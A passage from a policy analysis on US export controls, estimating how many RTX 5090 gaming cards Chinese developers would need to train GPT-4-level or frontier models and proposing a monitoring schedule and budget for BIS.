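| Sixfold | 3,070 | 510 |
| Tenfold | 1,840 | 180 |

BIS's threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies is now about a tenth of the standard cluster. At a sixfold yearly gain, that margin would disappear in about 16 months.

This calculation can't be extended very far, because an average gain across many models doesn't hold for every ability and every size of model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and three and a half years of sixfold annual gains would cut 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.9 × 10²². Luo, Cui and colleagues used roughly that much compute to train their 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s. It seems implausible that such a small model could match GPT-4 in every area, since it has little room for factual knowledge.

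Some gains may also depend on hardware that gaming cards lack. A method that saves computation by exchanging more data between GPUs could help H100s more than RTX 5090s. Other gains may stay secret for a while inside the company that found them, or rely on text generated by a stronger model.

The frontier raises a different problem, because the best models keep improving. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier run may therefore need far fewer cards than the 1.1 million RTX 5090s that Epoch's comparison with Grok 4 implied. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 184,000, about a sixth as many.

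Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high, and that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A count based on the final training run leaves out the many experiments a developer runs beforehand. A Chinese developer with less efficient methods than Anthropic's would also need more cards.

A monitor should therefore track both how many cards are needed to reach a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, and how many are needed to match the best current models. The first number should fall steadily, while the second could rise or fall.

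### A review routine

Some of this information is available the same day, and some takes years. The table lists a suggested update schedule for each indicator. The delays are approximate, and the events in the last column are reasons to update an indicator ahead of schedule.

| Indicator | Delay | Regular update | Event that forces an early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications to BIS under the license exception | None, since exporters file at least 25 days before the first shipment | Weekly | Large orders from a new buyer |
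| Prices and rents, in China and elsewhere | A few days | Weekly | The premium doubles or disappears |
| US and Chinese rules | Same day for published rules, weeks or months for letters and informal orders | Weekly | A new rule, an expiry date, or a change in Beijing's import approvals |
| Tenders and rental listings | Days to weeks | Monthly | An order for more than 1,000 gaming cards, or for a fast network to link them |
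| Customs records | One to two months | Monthly | A credible report of a new route |
| Nvidia's results | Three to four weeks after the quarter | Quarterly | Nvidia stops or resumes sales to a region |
| Worldwide card shipments | About two months after the quarter | Quarterly | A new top model or a new version for China |
| Cards needed for a given ability | Months, until developers publish | Quarterly | A published training run on several hundred gaming cards |
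| Court cases | Seven months to three years after the shipments | Twice a year | The first case with thousands of gaming cards |

The estimate of how many cards a given ability requires should be updated quarterly because it may change quickly. If the number required falls sixfold a year, an estimate will be 1.6 times the current number after three months and 2.4 times after six. Court cases need less attention, since a prosecution in late 2026 may concern shipments from 2023. They show how smugglers worked at that time but are weak evidence of current routes.

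Delays add up when an estimate combines several sources. A card that leaves the factory in early July appears in the quarterly shipment total around the end of November, almost five months later. Over a similar period, the price in China rose 150 percent. A monitor should therefore use fast indicators such as prices to decide when to look again, and slower ones such as customs records to revise the count.

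Each estimate should list its date, the card versions and regions it covers, the rules in force and the price per card. When one of these changes, the analyst should calculate the estimate for the same period using both the old and new methods. For example, if the 2026 estimate adds the RTX 5090 D and is twice the 2025 estimate, the analyst can tell only by comparing the two methods whether more cards arrived or more types were counted.

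The November rule sets deadlines in 2027, and Nvidia had told customers to expect the first commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 in the first quarter of that year. If those deliveries start after all, Chinese companies will have less reason to buy gaming cards for inference. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the monitor will need to check whether the final wording still leaves out gaming cards.

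### What BIS can manage

In 2024, IAPS described BIS as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools and methods. It urged Congress to grant the agency's request to raise its budget from $191 million to $223 million for fiscal year 2025. Congress left the budget unchanged that year, then raised it to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. BIS has roughly 500 to 600 staff for all its work, which also covers goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts. It has about a dozen officers stationed abroad.

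If the routine took five analysts at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, and another $750,000 for commercial trade and price data, it would cost $2 million, less than 1 percent of the budget. BIS's tools are probably a bigger obstacle than money. To use license-exception notifications, export filings and Nvidia's sales records together, BIS needs a system that matches company names, addresses and products across all three and flags changes automatically. IAPS thought the agency's tools were a big enough problem to publish a separate report on modernizing BIS, *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*.

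Following up on the analysts' findings would be much harder, because BIS already has more to review under the November 2026 rule and from the H200 applications. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the staff who have to enforce it may have had limited influence on its thresholds.

Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to support enforcement. The agencies probably are for data centers inside China, because BIS cannot inspect them. BIS has better records of prices, product versions and shipments, and does not need secret sources to track them.

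The follow-up work will also grow as training becomes more efficient. Many more owners can collect 3,070 cards than 18,400, and BIS would have to check each of them.
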